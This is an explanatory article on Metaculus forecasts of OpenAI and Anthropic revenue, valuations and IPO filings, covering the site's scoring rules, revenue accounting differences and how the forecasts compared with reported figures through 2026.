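# Metaculus forecasts of OpenAI and Anthropic revenue and valuations

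## What Metaculus asks about the two companies, and how to read its forecasts

Metaculus is a website where members of the public forecast events. More than a dozen of its questions concern the finances of OpenAI and Anthropic, the American companies behind the AI systems ChatGPT and Claude. They cover how much the companies will earn, what they will be worth, whether OpenAI's early investors will reach the ceiling on their returns, and when the companies will offer shares to the public.

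OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory and released ChatGPT in November 2022. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, sells Claude largely to businesses. Axios (2026) reported in July 2026 that the two were on track for a combined revenue rate of about $120 billion a year, with about 60% of it from Anthropic. For nearly all of the period the forecasts cover, both companies were private and had no duty to publish accounts, so forecasters, like other outsiders, had to rely on company announcements and press reports.

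The physicist Anthony Aguirre and the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin started Metaculus, which is now a public benefit corporation. Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* explains that anyone can sign up and forecast. Users state their probabilities directly and the site combines them, whereas in a prediction market, traders buy and sell shares in an outcome and the price serves as the forecast.

### From opening date to resolution

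Staff or users write a question, and moderators edit it before it opens. Each question has resolution criteria, the written rules for deciding which outcome counts. Metaculus likens these criteria to a legal contract, and they override the background text if the two conflict.

Forecasting on a question runs from its opening date to its closing date. Administrators resolve the question once the outcome is known, which can be much later. *What will OpenAI's estimated Annual Recurring Revenue (ARR) be in 2024?* (MaxR, 2023) has a closing date of 31 December 2024 and a resolution date a year later, which left time for reports about 2024 to come out. By contrast, *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic have revenue of at least $100B in 2027?* (IY, 2025) closes on 1 July 2027, so even the last forecasters will have seen only half of the year in question.

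Metaculus questions normally resolve as Yes, No or a number. Administrators can also declare a question Ambiguous if nobody can establish what happened, or Annulled if the facts are clear but an assumption behind the question has failed. Forecasters receive no score in either case. Questions about a private company's revenue seem more likely than most to resolve as Ambiguous, because press reports may conflict or never appear.

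### The community prediction

Forecasters can change or withdraw their forecasts until a question closes. Metaculus combines the current forecasts into a community prediction. On a yes/no question, this is the median, with more weight on recent forecasts. If three people answer 80%, 60% and 20%, the unweighted median is 60%, and it stays at 60% if the third person drops to 1%.

For a multiple-choice question, the site takes a weighted median for each option and rescales the results to add up to 100%. For a numeric question, each forecaster draws a probability curve over a range of values, and the site averages the curves, again giving recent ones more weight. It reports the combined curve's median and interquartile range, which is the middle half of the forecast, with a 25% chance that the outcome falls below it and a 25% chance that it falls above. If the range of values has an open end,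 forecasters can also put probability beyond that end.

Yes/no forecasts often come with a bracket too, as in "60% (50%–70%)". The bracket covers the middle half of the forecasters' individual answers, so it measures how much they disagree. A 60% forecast still means a 40% chance of No, however narrow the bracket is.

For a while after a question opens, Metaculus hides the community prediction, so that the first few answers do not anchor the later ones.

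### The baseline score

Metaculus scores forecasters in several ways. The simplest is the baseline score, which compares a forecast with pure chance. For a yes/no question, Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives a formula that reduces to

baseline score = 100 × (log₂ P + 1)

where P is the probability that the forecaster gave to the outcome that happened. A forecast of 50% scores 0, and certainty in the right answer would score 100. The site accepts only forecasts between 0.1% and 99.9%, so actual scores run from −897 to +99.9.

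Imagine a forecaster is asked whether a hypothetical company will earn more than $10 billion next year. An answer of 75% scores +58.5 if it does and −100 if it does not. If she believes the probability is 75%, her expected score is 0.75 × 58.5 − 0.25 × 100, or about +19. If she exaggerates and answers 95%, she scores either +92.6 or −332, and her expected score falls to about −14. Statisticians call a scoring rule "proper" when, as here, an honest forecast gives the best expected score.

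The other question types use the same idea. With N options, the formula is 100 × (ln P − ln(1/N)) / ln N, where P is the probability the forecaster gave the right option. On a question with six options, a forecaster who gave it one-sixth scores zero. For numeric questions, the formula is 100 × (ln f − ln b) / 2, where f is the height of the forecaster's probability curve at the true value, on a scale where a flat curve across the whole range has height 1. The baseline b is 1 if the range is closed, 0.95 if one end is open and 0.9 if both are. If the true value lies outside the range, Metaculus scores the forecast like a yes/no forecast on whether that would happen.

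All these scores are averages over the planned life of the question. A forecaster scores 0 for any time before her first forecast and for any time between an early resolution and the planned closing date. This matters for Metaculus' *Which year will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic first reach a valuation of ...* (2025), which asks about a $1 trillion valuation and opened in June 2025 with a closing date of January 2030. If a company reached that valuation at the end of 2026, every forecaster would score 0 for about the last two-thirds of the planned period, however good the forecasts were.

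Chance is also a low standard to beat. Across all yes/no questions resolved by November 2023, the average baseline score was +13, about what a forecaster would get by always giving the right answer a 55% probability. Metaculus cautions that a score on a single question is not very informative.

### What the questions measure

Annualized revenue, also called the run rate, is revenue over a recent short period, usually a month, scaled up to a full year. Calendar-year revenue is what the company records from January through December. The two can differ widely when a company is growing fast. If monthly revenue climbs steadily from $1 billion in January to $2 billion in December, the company records $18 billion for the year but ends it with a run rate of $24 billion. Comparing a forecast of one with a report of the other would produce a large error unrelated to forecasting skill.

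MaxR's question uses another term, "annual recurring revenue". Strictly, this means only revenue from subscriptions and contracts that a company expects to continue, but journalists often use it to mean the whole run rate.

The two companies also count revenue from cloud sales differently. Both sell some of their AI through cloud providers such as Amazon and Microsoft. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, Anthropic books everything the customer pays on these sales (gross booking), while OpenAI books only the share that the provider passes on (net booking). If a customer paid $100 and the provider passed on $60, Anthropic would book $100 of revenue and OpenAI would book $60.

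A private company's value usually comes from its latest funding round. The post-money valuation is the value implied by the share price in that round, including the new money. PitchBook (2026) lists a February 2026 round in which Anthropic raised $30 billion at a post-money valuation of $380 billion, so the new investors bought about 8% of a company valued at $350 billion before their investment. Once a company has listed, its value is its market capitalization, which is the share price multiplied by the number of shares outstanding. Market capitalization changes every trading day, while a post-money valuation stays the same until the next deal, so a question that compares a listed company with a private one may be comparing a current price with an outdated one.

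Rapid revenue growth does not guarantee profit. Nolan (2026), in *A reported OpenAI IPO later this year may test investor tolerance*, described OpenAI's expected listing as a test of how long investors would tolerate its cash burn. In 2019 OpenAI limited its first outside investors to returns of 100 times their money. The oldest question, Metaculus' *Will OpenAI reach its profit cap for the first round of investors by 2035?* (2020), is about whether those investors will reach that limit, which is a narrower matter than annual profit.

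An initial public offering (IPO) is a company's first sale of shares to the public. In the United States, the company must register the sale with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on a form called an S-1. It may first submit a draft confidentially, which lets the SEC comment before investors and rivals can see the accounts. According to FutureSearch's *When will OpenAI's shares begin trading publicly on a US stock exchange*, the S-1 must become public at least 15 days before the roadshow, the series of meetings where the company pitches its shares to investors.

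Months can pass between a confidential submission and a public filing. Morningstar's *What Happens if OpenAI Delays Its IPO to 2027?* reports that OpenAI disclosed a confidential submission in 2026, but FutureSearch found no public S-1 from the company as of 13 November. Anthropic had made a confidential submission by the start of June, as Garfinkle (2026) reported. The answer to whether a company will "file an S-1" by some date can therefore depend on whether the question's resolution criteria count a confidential draft.

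### The questions

Most of the questions from 2026 appear in a list of related questions on a Metaculus page archived in June 2026. The page is for *Before October 1, 2024, will OpenAI announce on the news section of ...*, a question about IPO plans. The list omits question numbers and opening dates, so the table below has dashes in their place. Longer questions are reworded in the table.

| Number | Question | Opened | Forecasters | Status |
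|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4873 | Will OpenAI reach its profit cap for the first round of investors by 2035? | 23 Aug 2020 | 73 | Closing date 1 Jan 2035 |
| 19995 | What will OpenAI's estimated Annual Recurring Revenue (ARR) be in 2024? | 23 Nov 2023 | 12 | Closed 31 Dec 2024 |
| 26842 | Will OpenAI announce plans for an IPO in the news section of its website before October 1, 2024? | 2024 | 32 | Resolved |
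| 27020 | Will Anthropic announce plans for an IPO in the news section of its website before October 1, 2024? | 2024 | 32 | Resolved |
| 30756 | What will the publicly reported annualized revenues of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI add up to by December 31, 2025? | 4 Dec 2024 | 13 | Closing date 31 Dec 2025 |
| 35037 | Same wording as 30756 | 9 Feb 2025 | 9 | Closed 17 Feb 2025 |
| 38405 | Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic have revenue of at least $100B in 2027? | 11 Jun 2025 | 128 | Closing date 1 Jul 2027 |
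| 38601 | In which year will OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic first be valued at $1 trillion or more? | 11 Jun 2025 | 73 | Closing date 1 Jan 2030 |
| 39671 | Will the community prediction be higher than 45.00% on 2025-09-11 for question 38405? | 4 Sep 2025 | 84 | Closed 4 Sep 2025 |
| – | Will OpenAI file for an IPO in 2026? | – | 784 | Open in the June 2026 copy |
| – | Will Anthropic file an S-1 before July 1, 2026? | – | 119 | Deadline has passed |
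| – | Will OpenAI file an S-1 before 2027? | – | 40 | Open in the June 2026 copy |
| – | Will OpenAI file an S-1 for an IPO with the SEC before September 1, 2026? | – | 3 | Deadline has passed |
| – | OpenAI 2026 revenue | – | 12 | Open in the June 2026 copy |
| – | OpenAI or Anthropic — higher valuation on Jan 1, 2027? | – | 4 | Open in the June 2026 copy |
| – | Will the top two AI labs have an annual run rate above $1T (2026 USD) in 2030? | – | 9 | Open in a June 2026 copy |

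Question 39671 asks where the forecast on question 38405 would stand a week later, so its percentage is not the probability that any company will earn $100 billion.

### Small crowds, bots and old copies

The question on an OpenAI filing was an exception in drawing 784 forecasters. The revenue questions for 2024, 2025 and 2026 drew about a dozen each, and in a group that size two or three newcomers can shift the median noticeably. For example, question 35037 repeated the wording of 30756 for a Harvard student group, and in February 2025 its nine forecasters produced a median of $18.2 billion. A copy of the original question stored the same month shows a median of $15.7 billion from seven forecasters. Some of the gap may come from forecasts made earlier, but groups this small can differ this much by chance.

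The forecasters are also self-selected. Question 38405 is tagged "AI 2027", after a widely read scenario published in April 2025 in which AI progress becomes extremely fast. People who follow that tag may be more likely than most people to expect huge revenues.

Some of the forecasters were bots. Metaculus normally leaves bots out of the community prediction, but question 26842 belonged to a 2024 tournament for AI forecasters, and its twin, Metaculus' *Before October 1, 2024, will Anthropic announce on the news section of ...*, has the setting "Include Bots: Yes". Question 39671 has the same setting. The rules of one such Metaculus tournament forbid any human in the loop and use the human community prediction as the benchmark for the bots. A bot's forecast can still be useful. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reported that an AI took third place in the Metaculus Cup,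 a contest in which leading humans also compete. But that result came about two years after the IPO questions, so it doesn't show how good the 2024 bots were.

Questions 38405 and 38601 name DeepMind, but in practice both are about OpenAI and Anthropic. Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, which does not report separate revenue for it, and DeepMind has no market price of its own.

Forecaster counts vary between copies of the same page in ways that growth cannot explain. For question 38405, Metaculus showed 118 forecasters in September 2025, IY's question page showed 141 at the end of October, and a list from mid-November showed 85. Some counts may include bots or people who have withdrawn, so the counts in the table are only approximate.

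Dates need the most care, because an archived page may show data from months before it was stored. The copy cannot be older than the latest news headline on it, and the wording of the closing date can show whether the question was still open. One copy of question 30756, stored in June 2026, still has "Closes: Dec 31, 2025" where a finished question would have "Closed", so its forecast almost certainly dates from 2025.

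The most misleading case is a copy of question 38405, also stored in June 2026, that shows a community prediction of 82.5%. Only two people had forecast when the site generated that page, and the question had 118 forecasters by September 2025, so the copy appears to date from the question's opening in June 2025. The 82.5% is the view of two early users, not a forecast from 2026.

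## What the companies earned: reported figures and Epoch AI's tracking

On 30 September 2025, Epoch AI launched a public database that can be used to check the revenue forecasts. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Companies Data Hub* (2025), the database covers revenue, funding, valuations, staff numbers, computing costs and product usage.

### How Epoch AI builds its database

Epoch AI takes its figures from company announcements, executives' statements and established news outlets, and uses no proprietary data. For each figure, it records the date it applies to, the publication date, the source, and notes that often quote the source. Epoch AI counts 74 revenue records, and only 17 have a second source.

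Each record is rated "Confident" or "Likely", depending on how credible the source is and how specific the report is. Epoch AI warns users not to treat any single data point as fully reliable, since companies sometimes make false claims and may follow different accounting practices. In an earlier analysis of 2023 and 2024 revenue, Epoch AI put a 90% interval of plus or minus 30% around each reported figure, which seems a sensible margin for the press figures below.

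Some reports give annualized revenue and others annual recurring revenue. Epoch AI considers the two likely to be similar for most AI companies. Anthropic may be an exception, because much of its revenue might not count as recurring under a strict definition. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by a firm that researches private companies, attributes 79% of the company's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 to usage charges and 21% to subscriptions. Dina (2026), in *'We must pay Google the difference'*, reports that Anthropic also warned in a draft of its prospectus that many of its largest customers have no long-term contracts.

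Epoch AI calculates some of its run rates by multiplying a quarter's revenue by four. When a company is growing fast, the result is out of date by the end of the quarter. Anthropic's revenue for the second quarter of 2026 works out at $46 billion a year, but by the end of July its run rate was $65 billion.

Epoch AI has no formal rule for which companies to include in its database, and it has left out Alibaba for lack of data. For revenue, it has focused on companies that do little besides AI, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Its earlier analysis also excluded what Microsoft earns by selling access to other companies' models, mainly OpenAI's. Microsoft's AI sales were reportedly running at $13 billion a year in January 2025, more than twice OpenAI's run rate at the time.

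### The figures for each company

Sources disagree on OpenAI's early run rates. Epoch AI's earlier analysis gives $1.6 billion for 30 December 2023. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic at $2.1 billion at the start of 2024, which leaves about $2 billion for OpenAI. A year later, the estimates range from Epoch AI's $5 billion to the "roughly $6 billion" that *OpenAI forecasts its revenue will top $280 billion in 2030* (Ghaffary, 2026) attributes to OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar. Friar put the figure for 2025 at more than $20 billion.

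The best figure for OpenAI's calendar-year revenue in 2025 is $13.07 billion. According to capefearadvisors in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, it comes from an audited statement that the journalist Ed Zitron made public and the Financial Times verified. Bloomberg reported in October that OpenAI expected to book about $35 billion in 2026 and end that year with a run rate of $70 billion or more, according to 董's summary in *万亿估值背后的“数字口径游戏”*.

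| OpenAI | Run rate at year-end | Calendar-year revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $1.6B to $2.0B | about $1B |
| 2024 | $5B to $6B | about $3.5B (calculated below) |
| 2025 | over $20B | $13.07B |
| 2026 | almost $50B in September | about $35B (company projection) |

Anthropic's record is firmer because its annual totals come from the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) it filed with the SEC on 26 October. Rijo (2026) reports them in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*. The run rates still come from sources other than the company's accounts. InterCapital's *meet the father of claude*, a piece of investor research, gives those for January 2024 and the ends of 2024 and 2025. FutureSearch's *Anthropic Revenue, ARR and Valuation Forecast, 2026 to 2027* (2026) cites a Reuters report for the latest run rate, from July 2026.

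| Anthropic | Run rate at year-end | Calendar-year revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | about $0.09B | $0.041B |
| 2024 | about $1B | $0.386B |
| 2025 | $9B | $4.585B |
| 2026 | $65B at the end of July | $33.2B in the first nine months |

Anthropic calculates its run rate by multiplying the last 28 days of usage charges by 13 and adding a month of subscriptions multiplied by 12, according to Karen Kwok of Reuters Breakingviews (quoted in Willison, 2026). A 28-day window always contains four of each weekday, so a month with an extra weekend doesn't distort the result.

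You and Bye put the combined run rate at $2.1 billion at the start of 2024, $6.5 billion at the start of 2025, $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August 2026. It roughly tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025, and increased 3.5-fold in under eight months of 2026. They caution that growth may have slowed within 2026. The total nearly doubled in the first quarter, to about $55 billion, but took around four months to double again.

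### How $9 billion and $4.6 billion can both be right

Anthropic ended 2025 with a revenue run rate of $9 billion, but its revenue for the year was only $4.6 billion because it earned much less in earlier months than in December.

Suppose a company's run rate grows at a steady exponential pace, multiplying by g over the year and finishing at R. When a fraction t of the year has passed, the run rate is (R/g) × gᵗ. Integrating this from t = 0 to t = 1 gives the revenue for the year:

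calendar-year revenue = R × (1 − 1/g) / ln g

A company that doubles its run rate over a year books revenue equal to 72% of its final run rate, while one that grows ninefold books only 40%. Anthropic's run rate grew ninefold in 2025 (g = 9) to $9 billion (R), so the formula gives revenue of $8 billion / 2.197, or about $3.6 billion.

The company booked about $0.9 billion more than that. The quarterly figures, calculated from Rijo's and Sacra's totals, show where the difference arose.

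| 2025 | Steady ninefold growth | Booked |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $0.33B | $0.38B |
| Second quarter | $0.58B | $0.79B |
| Third quarter | $1.00B | $1.38B |
| Fourth quarter | $1.73B | $2.04B |
| Year | $3.64B | $4.59B |

Epoch AI found that Anthropic's run rate grew from $1 billion to $5 billion in the first seven months of the year, whereas steady growth would have brought it to $3.6 billion by then. The company therefore earned more in the rest of the year than the formula assumes. Splitting the year at the end of July and applying the formula to each part gives $4.3 billion. The remaining difference of $0.3 billion is well within the uncertainty of the press figures.

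If the two companies' combined run rate had grown from $6.5 billion to $30 billion at a constant percentage rate, their 2025 revenue would have been $15.4 billion. They booked $17.7 billion, or 15% more. OpenAI's growth also came somewhat early, with its run rate reaching $13 billion by August, but that accounts for only about a third of OpenAI's share of the gap. The press may have understated some of OpenAI's run rates, or OpenAI may have booked revenue that the run rate leaves out.

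The formula was more accurate for 2024. Anthropic's run rate rose from $87 million to $1 billion, which implies revenue of $374 million, and the company booked $386 million. OpenAI's run rate grew from $2 billion to $5.5 billion, which implies revenue of about $3.5 billion, the calculated entry in the table above.

OpenAI expects about $35 billion of revenue in 2026, less than the $41 billion it would earn if its run rate grew steadily from about $21 billion to $70 billion. This suggests that more of its growth will come late in the year. Its run rate at the end of March was about $25 billion, compared with $28 billion under steady growth.

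### Gross and net booking

Whether a company books revenue gross or net depends on how it sees its role in a sale made through a cloud provider. Accounting professor Francine McKenna, cited in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026), points to control of the customer relationship and responsibility for delivering the product. Anthropic considers itself the seller and treats the provider's cut as an expense. Both companies' methods comply with US accounting rules.

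According to FutureSearch, sales through the Amazon, Google and Microsoft marketplaces made up 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, or about $7.8 billion of $16.3 billion.

OpenAI reports its revenue partly gross and partly net. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic before the IPO*, which relays reporting by The Information, explains that OpenAI pays Microsoft 20% of its revenue but reports the total before that deduction. The exception is sales through Microsoft's Azure cloud, where OpenAI counts only its own share, which is also 20%. So $100 spent on OpenAI's models through Azure adds $20 to OpenAI's revenue, while $100 spent on Claude through Azure adds $100 to Anthropic's.

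This difference caused public confusion in 2026. In September, several news outlets put OpenAI's run rate at about $70 billion. On 8 October, a source told Reuters that OpenAI had told investors its September run rate was almost $50 billion (KSL, *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*). Mills found that the $70 billion figure was an attempt to restate OpenAI's revenue by Anthropic's method, because investors wanted to compare the two companies on the same basis. Epoch AI now lists $50 billion for September, with a note explaining the change.

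Which company looks bigger depends largely on the method. Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 annualizes to $68 billion, which is more than a third above OpenAI's $50 billion but roughly level with the restated $70 billion. The restated figure is uncertain. According to Bloomberg, investors who tried to put the two companies on the same basis concluded that they had too little information to do it accurately.

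Converting Anthropic's revenue to net is just as uncertain. If cloud providers keep a fraction s of marketplace sales, net booking would lower its first-half revenue by a fraction 0.48 × s. Revenue would fall by about 10% if the providers kept 20% of those sales, and by 24% if they kept 50%. FutureSearch estimated that a forced switch to net booking would reduce Anthropic's run rate by 20% to 40%. On the first-half figures, a reduction of that size would require the providers to keep between 42% and 83% of marketplace sales, which seems high for a reseller.

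Any combined total, including You and Bye's $105 billion, adds Anthropic's gross revenue figure to OpenAI's largely net one. Because Anthropic's share of the total rose from 15% at the start of 2025 to 62% in August 2026, this mismatch also inflates measured growth, though probably only slightly. Taking 20% off Anthropic's figure at both dates lowers the latest total to $92 billion and the companies' combined growth over the period from about 16-fold to 15-fold.

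### Anthropic's slower third quarter

On 2 November 2026 Anthropic added its third-quarter results to the S-1. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that revenue was $17.0 billion, up 47% from the second quarter. Revenue had grown 144% in the second quarter. The increase in dollars was also smaller, at $5.4 billion in the third quarter compared with $6.8 billion in the second.

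Price cuts explain little of the slowdown. Anthropic estimated that lower prices on new models and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. Without them, growth would have been about 52%.

A shortage of computing power may have mattered more. FutureSearch notes that Anthropic says it has been short of computing capacity and expects its growth to slow over time. Anthropic is also cutting off customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms. It estimates that they brought in 5% to 7% of its revenue, or roughly $2 billion, in the first nine months of 2026.

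The first half of 2026 looks like an exception in the longer record. Revenue grew 48% in the last quarter of 2025, then 132% and 144% in the next two quarters, before growth returned to 47%. If that last rate continued for a year, revenue would still multiply 4.6 times.

Anthropic left its October run rate blank in the S-1, but Sacra estimates it at $80 billion. If fourth-quarter revenue only matched the third quarter's, Anthropic's 2026 revenue would be about $50 billion.

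## Revenue forecasts against what happened

### OpenAI's revenue in 2024

In the oldest revenue question, MaxR asked about OpenAI's annual recurring revenue in 2024. When the question closed, the median of 12 forecasters was $4.07 billion, with an interquartile range of $3.60 billion to $4.69 billion.

The accuracy of that forecast depends on which kind of revenue the question means. In *OpenAI hits $10 billion in annual recurring revenue fueled by ChatGPT growth*, Willison quotes a 2025 CNBC report that put OpenAI's recurring revenue for 2024 at around $5.5 billion, which is 35% above the median and well outside the range. But some forecasters may have meant sales for the whole year. Willison (2024) quotes a New York Times report from September 2024 that OpenAI expected about $3.7 billion in sales that year, which falls inside the range.

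The $5.5 billion figure fits the question's title better. Metaculus had not resolved the question by mid-November 2025, more than ten months after it closed.

If $5.5 billion is correct, the forecasts were too low even on 31 December 2024, when the outcome was already settled. The Times report also put OpenAI's August revenue at $300 million, or $3.6 billion a year. A forecaster who started from that figure and allowed for a little growth would have reached about $4 billion. The error was probably due more to the delay before run rates become public than to poor foresight.

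### The three-company total for 2025

In question 30756, forecasters predicted the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI at the end of 2025. The actual figure was about $30.4 billion.

| Date of forecast | Median | Interquartile range | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early February 2025 | $15.7B | $8.7B to $29.8B | 7 |
| 17 February 2025 (Harvard group's version) | $18.2B | $13.8B to $26.2B | 9 |
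| Mid-March 2025 | $17.5B | $11.1B to $28.3B | 9 |
| Mid-August 2025 | $29.9B | – | 13 |

The early medians were little more than half the actual figure of $30.4 billion. But the Metaculus forecasters' upper quartile in early February was $29.8 billion, so they collectively gave a result that high roughly a 25% chance. The Harvard students were more confident and did worse, since the actual figure was well above their upper quartile.

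By mid-August the Metaculus median was within 2% of the outcome. Much of that improvement came from news that OpenAI's run rate had reached $13 billion and Anthropic's $5 billion, a total of $18 billion (xAI's was below $1 billion, according to You and Bye). The two companies' combined run rate had been about $6.4 billion at the start of the year, so it had been growing at a pace of 5.9-fold a year, far faster than the February forecasters had expected.

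The August forecasters still had to predict a rise of about two-thirds in under five months. Their median forecast implied growth of about 3.4-fold a year from the start of August, and the actual pace was about 3.5-fold. They correctly predicted that growth would slow from its early-2025 pace, and were roughly right about how much.

### The AI Digest survey

A much larger group forecast the same quantity in a survey of predictions for 2025 run by AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress. The survey's organizers also contributed question 30756 to Metaculus. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports that the survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and drew 421 respondents, who could skip any question. The 317 who answered the revenue question had a median forecast of $16 billion.

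The revenue forecasts were much too low, even though the respondents were not AI skeptics. According to Epoch AI, which analyzed the results, half of them expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. The median forecasts for AI test scores were mostly close, and respondents overestimated how worried the public would become about technology.

Respondents were also overconfident. They could add an 80% interval to each forecast, a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. Only 57.7% of the 111 valid intervals for revenue contained the actual figure, the lowest share for any of the seven questions with intervals. But all 111 depended on the same outcome, so one unusual year could make a reasonable group look badly overconfident.

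Epoch AI considers three explanations for the low median. One is that respondents confused annualized revenue with full-year revenue. OpenAI and Anthropic together booked $17.7 billion in 2025, close to the survey's $16 billion, which fits this explanation. But the survey gave respondents an annualized starting figure, so anyone who multiplied it by an expected growth rate would have reached the same answer even if they had confused the two. Of the 33 respondents who explained their revenue forecasts, nine clearly referred to annualized revenue and two to full-year revenue. The other 22 explanations were too vague to classify, so this is only weak evidence.

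Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the survey overall, predicted about $17 billion. She writes in Planned Obsolescence that she misread the question as asking for total revenue in 2025. She then realized that this hadn't mattered, because she must have made her forecast by multiplying the survey's starting figure.

The second explanation is that the starting figure was too low. The survey put the three companies' current revenue at $4.7 billion, using an August 2024 figure for OpenAI. Epoch AI later estimated $6.4 billion for the end of 2024. The third explanation is that revenue grew faster than respondents expected.

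The last two can be separated with a little arithmetic:

- **Total error:** 30.4 / 16 = 1.90
- **Error in the starting figure:** 6.4 / 4.7 = 1.36
- **Expected growth:** 16 / 4.7 = 3.40-fold
- **Actual growth:** 30.4 / 6.4 = 4.75-fold
- **Error in growth:** 4.75 / 3.40 = 1.40

The two errors, factors of 1.36 and 1.40, multiply to the total error of 1.90. They were almost equally large, with growth accounting for slightly more than half of the total on a logarithmic scale.

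Epoch AI attributes more of the error to underestimated growth. It notes that many respondents seemed to expect revenue to double or triple, and that tripling the corrected starting figure gives only $19.2 billion. But the median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which would have given $21.8 billion from the corrected figure. Although that is still 28% too low, a more current figure in the survey would have removed a large part of the error.

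### Would extrapolation have done better?

The simplest alternative to asking a crowd is to assume that the previous year's growth will continue. The combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic grew 3.1-fold in 2024. Another year at that pace would have taken it from $6.5 billion to about $20 billion. That forecast would have been closer than the survey median but still a third too low.

Extrapolating each company separately works better. OpenAI's run rate grew 2.75-fold in 2024 to $5.5 billion, and Anthropic's grew about 11.5-fold to $1 billion. Repeating those rates in 2025 gives $15.1 billion for OpenAI and $11.5 billion for Anthropic, or $26.6 billion in total. This is higher than a combined extrapolation because Anthropic, which grows faster, makes up more of the total each year. The method was partly lucky, because it overestimates Anthropic, which reached $9 billion, and underestimates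 OpenAI, which passed $20 billion, so the errors partly offset each other. It also relies on figures that forecasters in December 2024 may not have had.

In 2025, Epoch AI found that OpenAI's run rate had grown 3.2-fold a year since the end of 2023 and was on track to pass $20 billion by the end of 2025, which it did.

In early 2026, Epoch AI fitted a constant growth rate to each company's revenue run rate from when it first reached $1 billion. The fitted rates were 3.4-fold a year for OpenAI (90% interval 3.3 to 3.6) and 10-fold a year for Anthropic (8 to 12). If those trends continued, Anthropic would overtake OpenAI in August 2026 (90% interval February 2026 to April 2027), at a run rate of about $43 billion.

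The calculation behind a crossover date is short. If OpenAI starts at O and Anthropic at A, and their revenues multiply by p and q each year, they meet after

t = ln(O/A) / ln(q/p) years.

If run rates at the end of 2025 were about $21 billion for OpenAI and $9 billion for Anthropic, as reported, the formula has Anthropic catching up after 0.79 years, in mid-October 2026, at about $55 billion. Epoch AI's date is two months earlier because its fitted line for Anthropic was somewhat above the reported $9 billion at the end of 2025.

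Epoch AI warned that its intervals covered only statistical noise in the data and that growth this fast often slows as companies get bigger. It also noted that both companies expected slower growth, with OpenAI reportedly budgeting for 2.2-fold growth in 2026 and Anthropic projecting 4-fold or less. There was weak evidence that Anthropic's growth had already slowed to 7-fold a year since July 2025, which would have moved the crossover to December 2026. In a shorter post on the same research, Epoch AI called extrapolating recent trends an "aggressive" way to forecast revenue.

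Epoch AI's central forecast for when Anthropic's revenue would overtake OpenAI's was too late. Anthropic's run rate was $14 billion in February 2026, and on 6 April the company announced that it had passed $30 billion (Willison 2026). OpenAI's was about $25 billion at the end of March. If Anthropic grew steadily between its two announcements, it overtook OpenAI in late March at around $25 billion. That is more than four months before Epoch AI's central date and at a much lower run rate than forecast, though inside the 90% interval.

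The companies' quarterly revenue points to a similar date. OpenAI earned $5.7 billion in the first quarter and $6.7 billion in the second, according to Sacra's *OpenAI*, while Anthropic earned about $4.7 billion and $11.6 billion.

Anthropic books cloud sales gross, so the exact date it passed OpenAI in revenue is uncertain, but probably only by weeks. Its run rate passed $47 billion in May. Even if net booking cut that by 40%, the top of the range FutureSearch considered, it would be $28 billion, above OpenAI's annualized second-quarter revenue of $26.8 billion.

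Epoch AI's forecast was close for OpenAI but much too low for Anthropic. Its trend for OpenAI implied about $43 billion in August 2026, and the actual figure was just over $40 billion. Its trend for Anthropic implied the same $43 billion, but Anthropic had already reached $65 billion by the end of July. Adjusting for the warning about slowing growth would have made the Anthropic forecast less accurate.

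In March 2026, traders on Manifold's *Will Anthropic's revenue run rate overtake OpenAI's in 2026*, a small play-money market, gave the event a 45% chance. Epoch AI's trends implied that it was considerably more likely than not, and it happened within weeks. The traders seem to have given the trend too little weight, as the survey respondents had a year earlier, though this is only one market.

### Forecasts for 2026

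After her forecast for 2025 missed, Cotra made a higher one for 2026. Her median for the three companies' combined annualized revenue in December 2026 is $110 billion, with a 20% chance of less than $60 billion and a 20% chance of more than $300 billion.

The companies' combined run rate has already passed her median. Anthropic's was about $81 billion on 31 October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026), and OpenAI's was about $50 billion at the end of September, for a total of about $131 billion. Unless revenue falls sharply in the last weeks of the year, the outcome will be above her median and very likely inside her range.

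Cotra describes her forecast of $110 billion as a roughly 5-fold increase, but it is 3.6 times her starting figure of $30.5 billion. A 5-fold increase would be about $152 billion. If OpenAI meets its target of $70 billion by the end of the year and Anthropic stays at $81 billion, the total will be $151 billion, so her multiple may prove more accurate than her dollar figure.

After a run of underestimates, the forecast on the Metaculus question "OpenAI 2026 revenue" may be an overestimate. In the first half of 2026, Metaculus showed a combined estimate of $50.7 billion from 12 forecasters, which is almost certainly too high if the question covers revenue booked during the calendar year.

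OpenAI's revenue rose nearly 50% in the third quarter, to $10 billion (The Straits Times, *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, 2026). That brings the total for the first nine months to $22.4 billion. Reaching $50.7 billion for the year would take $28.3 billion in the fourth quarter, almost three times third-quarter revenue.

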